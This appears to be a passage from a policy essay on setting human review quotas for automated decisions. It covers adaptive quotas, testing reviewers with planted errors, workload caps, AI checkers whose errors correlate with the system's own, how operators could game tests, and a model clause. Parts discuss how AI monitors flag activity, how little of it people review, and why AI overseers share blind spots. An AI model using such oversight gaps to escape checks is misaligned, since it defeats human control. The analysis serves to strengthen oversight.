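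The method has weaknesses that matter for a regulator. It adjusts slowly when errors are rare, and it assumes the reviewer is always right. If reviewers see 90% of errors but recognise only 60% of those, they catch 54% of all errors. The workload also rises whenever the score gets worse, so an operator with fixed staffing may be unable to follow the rule.

When a quota has fallen very low, reviewers are slow to detect new problems. Suppose the invented system has done so well that its operator reviews only 100 random decisions a day, and then an update doubles the error rate from 1% to 2%. Reviewers would recognise about 1.2 errors a day instead of 0.6. The operator would need around two weeks to tell this increase from chance, and in that time the system would make some 14,000 extra errors. With 1,000 random reviews a day, the operator would probably notice in a day or two.

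It is better to raise the quota as soon as the model changes than to wait for errors to appear. Complaints are also a good reason to raise it, but few complaints shouldn't be a reason to lower it, because many people with a good case never complain. If finding errors leads to more work, reviewers and their managers have a reason not to find them, so lowering the quota should also require a separate check that reviewers are still looking for errors.

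### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An operator can plant wrong decisions among the real ones, as airports do with fictional threats in X-ray images. If reviewers catch 60% of 200 planted errors, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.07

The true catch rate is therefore probably between 53% and 67%. At five minutes each, the 200 reviews take about 17 hours, which is little for a system with 70 full-time reviewers. The catch rate can also be used to correct the estimate of the system's error rate. If random reviews record errors in 0.6% of decisions, a catch rate in this range puts the true error rate between 0.9% and 1.1%, before allowing for chance in the random sample.

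The same 200 planted errors are too few to assess individual reviewers reliably. Seventy reviewers would see about three each, and even 20 each would measure a person's catch rate only to within about 21 percentage points. An employer that wants to compare reviewers needs to run the test for months.

Planting errors may also improve reviewers' attention, as bursts of cases with many targets did in Wolfe's experiments. But planting ten errors among 5,000 daily reviews would hardly change how rare errors are. An operator that wants this benefit has to plant many more or give reviewers separate practice sessions.

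The hardest part of testing reviewers with planted errors is making those errors resemble real ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes comparing how often a checker misses the system's own errors with how often it misses errors from an independent source. If reviewers miss 40% of planted errors but 60% of real ones, the ratio is 1.5, and the test makes them look better than they are. Measuring the ratio requires a slower second review to find real errors, but those errors can then be used in the next set of tests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends replaying near misses and outputs known to be bad.

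Some planted errors should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information. People may also miss omissions, because a missing document leaves nothing suspicious to look at. The software must remove planted cases before anyone acts on them, or the test could deny someone a benefit.

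### Load limits and a duty to slow down

Where possible, operators should use test results to cap the number of cases per reviewer. Suppose each of the 70 reviewers checks 72 random cases a day, at five minutes each, and catches 60% of the errors in them. Together they catch about 30 errors a day. If a manager raises the load to 100 cases and the catch rate falls to 40%, they do nearly 2,000 more reviews a day but catch only 28 errors. The fall to 40% is invented, but the smear screeners who worked faster also seem to have missed more. An operator could test several loads, plant errors at each, and set the cap just below the load at which the catch rate starts to drop.

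*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk. It also recommends that operators track how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on each one, how often reviewers override the system, and the results of tests with planted errors. These measures are useful together because time spent on a case doesn't prove that anyone read it.

A cap alone leaves excess cases waiting in a queue. Naito's condition, that incoming work must not exceed the time available to review it, has to hold on busy days as well as on average. Suppose a change in the law makes the invented system flag an extra 3,000 decisions a day. Its reviewers can handle about 5,000 a day, so after a week 21,000 cases are waiting, more than four days' work. Managers will then be under pressure to ignore the cap.

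The operator could hire enough reviewers for the peak. Handling 8,000 reviews a day would take about 110 people, and on ordinary days the extra 40 could do slower second reviews of randomly chosen cases. But no staffing level covers every possible peak, so the rule also needs to require that once a case has waited longer than a set time, the system stops issuing decisions of that kind until reviewers catch up.

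Delaying decisions may harm the people they affect. Holding back a decision to cut off someone's benefits usually doesn't hurt them, but holding back an approval could leave them without money for food. The operator needs a safe default for each type of decision, because a system that just stops can create a new emergency, as robotaxis did in the San Francisco power cut. Staff also need the power to pause the system and undo its actions, not only to approve or reject what it sends them.

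### Working back from a reliability target

Instead of choosing a percentage, a regulator could choose how often the final decision must be right and let the operator calculate the percentage. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Sixteen AI systems answered and stated how confident they were. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

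share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

For each system, the researchers used half of the questions to find the threshold that required the least human review, then tested the same threshold on the other half. A system passed only if the results supported reliability of at least 76% after allowing for chance.

| System | Correct without review | Share sent to reviewers | Reviewer accuracy needed to pass |
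|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | About 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | About 68% |

The two systems were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its confidence predicted its mistakes less reliably. A single review percentage set by law would be too high for one system or too low for the other. The last column, derived from the published results, shows that GPT-5.4's plan also leaves less room for careless reviewers.

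Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers were 90% accurate but didn't measure their accuracy. Under that assumption, no system could reach a target above 90%. The figure may be optimistic, because reviewers get the cases the AI found hardest. An operator would have to test its own reviewers on those cases before relying on such a plan.

Another risk is setting the quota from too little evidence. GLM-5.2 seemed to reach 76.2% with people reviewing only 10.9% of its answers, but it failed the test because the result was too close to the target to rule out luck. The researchers would also repeat the whole test after any important change to the AI, its tools or the kind of cases it handles. Retesting is expensive for a company that updates its model every month, but without it, the quota is based on a version of the system that is no longer in use.

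### Measuring results instead of staff

A law could go further and require a catch rate instead of specifying reviews or staff. The rate should be the share of *all* errors that the operator corrects, not just of those that reach reviewers. In the mixed plan, that share is about 15%. Estimating it requires random reviews to show how many errors there are, and planted errors to show how many errors reviewers miss.

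Even the catch rate can make an improved system look worse. If a new model eliminates the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones are fewer but harder to spot, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of them although the public is better off. A regulator should therefore also look at the error rate after review. The American food-benefit programme does this by charging states whose payment error rates are 6% or more and leaving them to decide how to reduce errors.

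In a November 2026 simulation, Chohlas-Wood examined what states could do about those charges. The simulation covered the 27 jurisdictions with estimated error rates of 6% or more and compared three ways of choosing what staff check before benefits go out.

| Method | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| AI flags specific errors | 19 |
| Risk score picks cases | 25 |
| AI flags first, then the riskiest unflagged cases | 26 |

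Where the risk score worked both alone and combined with AI flags, using it alone typically took about seven times as much staff time. AI flags alone took about a tenth of the staff time that risk scores did in California, but in Massachusetts they never reached the target, because too many errors came from information that applicants hadn't reported.

The cost advantage depends heavily on assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumes that 80% of AI flags point to real errors and that a reviewer takes five minutes to check one and gets 80% of the real errors fixed. At those rates, each correction takes about eight minutes. An ordinary check takes ten minutes and gets half of the errors fixed, so if one in ten checked items contained an error, each correction would take 200 minutes. No state has shown that AI can flag errors this well. The combined method still cost less in most places when Chohlas-Wood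 varied the assumptions, so a trial with real files seems worthwhile.

### AI reviewers that check first

AI can check every decision, which people usually can't. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 70% of the hypothetical system's errors, and 80% of its flags are correct. It would then flag 875 decisions a day. If people check all of these, spend their other 4,125 reviews on random unflagged decisions, and still recognise 60% of the errors they review, they catch about 430 errors a day, nearly three times as many as with the risk score. Even if the AI reviewer flagged only 30% of errors, people would catch about 200.

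AI companies already use this approach on their own systems. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people review about 50. That is about one flag in 2,000, and at most about one in a million of all records. This may be enough to learn what kinds of activity the monitors flag, but most flags get no human review, and reviewing flags alone reveals nothing about what the monitors miss.

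The main worry is that the AI reviewer and the system make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of models on true and false claims and measured how often both accepted a false one. If each model accepts a share p of false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

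If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to about 10%.

Using a model from another company as the checker may do little to reduce shared mistakes. In one set of tests based on the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models it rose slightly. A more accurate checker may help more. In the formula, cutting the error rate p from 20% to 10% at the original correlation reduces shared mistakes from about 10% to 4%.

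*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike, so the problem could grow. Adding more AI reviewers has had mixed results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that three AI reviewers tended to raise much the same criticisms of a scientific paper. In Litvak's test, by contrast, the best single system caught 71 of the planted errors and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also add up when an operator combines reviewers, so the gain may be smaller than it looks.

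Giving the checker different information is probably more useful than switching to a different brand of checker. Wang and colleagues examined failed agent runs and judged that an independent checker might have caught 74% of the failures by reading evidence the agents had ignored. A benefits checker, for example, could look up wages in a tax database instead of rereading the applicant's form.

A simple test can also reveal some shared errors without anyone knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give models two opposite statements, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if two models each accept both, they share an error. The test misses cases where both models consistently give the same wrong answer, so finding no shared errors is only weak evidence that there are none.

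Human reviewers can miss the same things the AI misses. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that breast lesions that are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI, and proposes testing clinicians and AI on the same cases to see where both fail. The operator should send such cases to someone with better information, or not automate them.

Even a mediocre AI reviewer can direct people to many more errors, so these problems are not a good reason to reject one. But it is dangerous to stop randomly reviewing the decisions the AI passes. In the example where it flags 30% of errors, those decisions contain 700 errors a day, and without random review nobody would know about them.

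### The case for simple fixed numbers

All of these designs are harder to enforce than a fixed percentage. An inspector needs only simple arithmetic to check whether a laboratory rechecked 10% of its slides. But the inspector would need a statistician's help, and data that companies may refuse to provide, to judge whether an operator correctly adjusted its quota, chose realistic test cases and estimated its catch rate.

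A fixed number is also hard to argue down. A company that wants fewer reviewers can find reasons why its risk score is good enough or why last month's errors were unusual. A manager defending the review team's budget has a much stronger case if the law requires a 5% review quota than if it requires review "appropriate to the risk". Fixed numbers also work from the first day, before anyone has data on errors. Results from Queensland's hospitals suggest that a simple staffing ratio can do a lot of good when more staff improve the result.

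These arguments strongly support setting a number, but they don't show that a number is enough by itself. A law can set a fixed minimum of random reviews and add tests of whether the reviews work. The minimum protects the budget and produces the data for the tests. An operator with good results could reduce its targeted reviews, but never its random ones below the minimum.

The minimum should include an absolute number, because a percentage yields too few reviews in small systems. A small sample is enough to find widespread failure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes audits of whether researchers understand work done by AI, calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of including a failure if a quarter of the work would fail. If 1% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 459 audits. A reasonable minimum for most operators is about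 300 reviews, which have a 95% chance of including a failure at that 1% rate.

### How operators could game the tests

Operators could inflate a measured catch rate by planting errors that are easy to spot, warning reviewers when a test is coming or sending the test cases to their best reviewers. An outside body should therefore choose the planted errors and insert them into the normal queue. Operators could also draw several random samples and report only the most favorable one, so they need to keep a record of every draw.

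Reviewers could score 100% by objecting to everything. To prevent this, a second person should judge a sample of their objections without knowing which decision the first reviewer preferred. This takes little work because objections are usually a small share of all reviews. Operators might also define errors so narrowly that few remain, so the definition has to come from the regulator or from a standard that the operator can't edit.

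The pass mark should allow for chance. With 200 planted errors and a pass mark of 50%, reviewers who catch 60% of errors on average would almost always pass, and those who catch 40% would almost always fail. Reviewers close to 50% would pass or fail largely by luck, so those who narrowly fail should be retested before any penalty.

### A model clause

The figures below are starting points. A regulator would want stricter ones where a wrong decision can injure someone or cost them their home.

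1. **Minimum review.** Each month, the operator must have competent people review at least 1% of the system's decisions, and no fewer than 300. It need not review more than 30,000 under this paragraph. If the system makes fewer than 300 decisions, people must review all of them. The operator must draw these decisions at random from those it has not selected under paragraph 2.
2. **Targeted review.** The operator must also review decisions that are more likely to be wrong or would do more harm if wrong. It must record how it selects them and how many it reviews.
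3. **Tests of reviewers.** Each quarter, a body independent of the operator must place at least 200 known errors among the reviewers' ordinary cases, and must have a second person judge at least 100 of the reviewers' objections, or all of them if there are fewer. If reviewers recognise fewer than half of the known errors, or if more than half of the objections are mistaken, the operator must correct the cause and repeat the test within 30 days.
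4. **Increases.** The operator must double the minimum in paragraph 1, including its upper limit, for at least 30 days after a material change to the system or its use. It must do the same whenever the estimated error rate or the number of upheld complaints exceeds the limit set by the regulator.
5. **Workload.** The operator must limit each reviewer's daily cases to a number at which reviewers have passed the test in paragraph 3. If a case waits for review longer than 24 hours, the operator must stop issuing decisions of that kind, and apply a default that protects the people affected, until reviewers have cleared the delay.
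6. **Reporting.** Each quarter, the operator must publish the number of decisions and reviews, the estimated error rate before and after review, the share of known errors that reviewers recognised and the longest wait. It must keep a record of every random draw for inspection.
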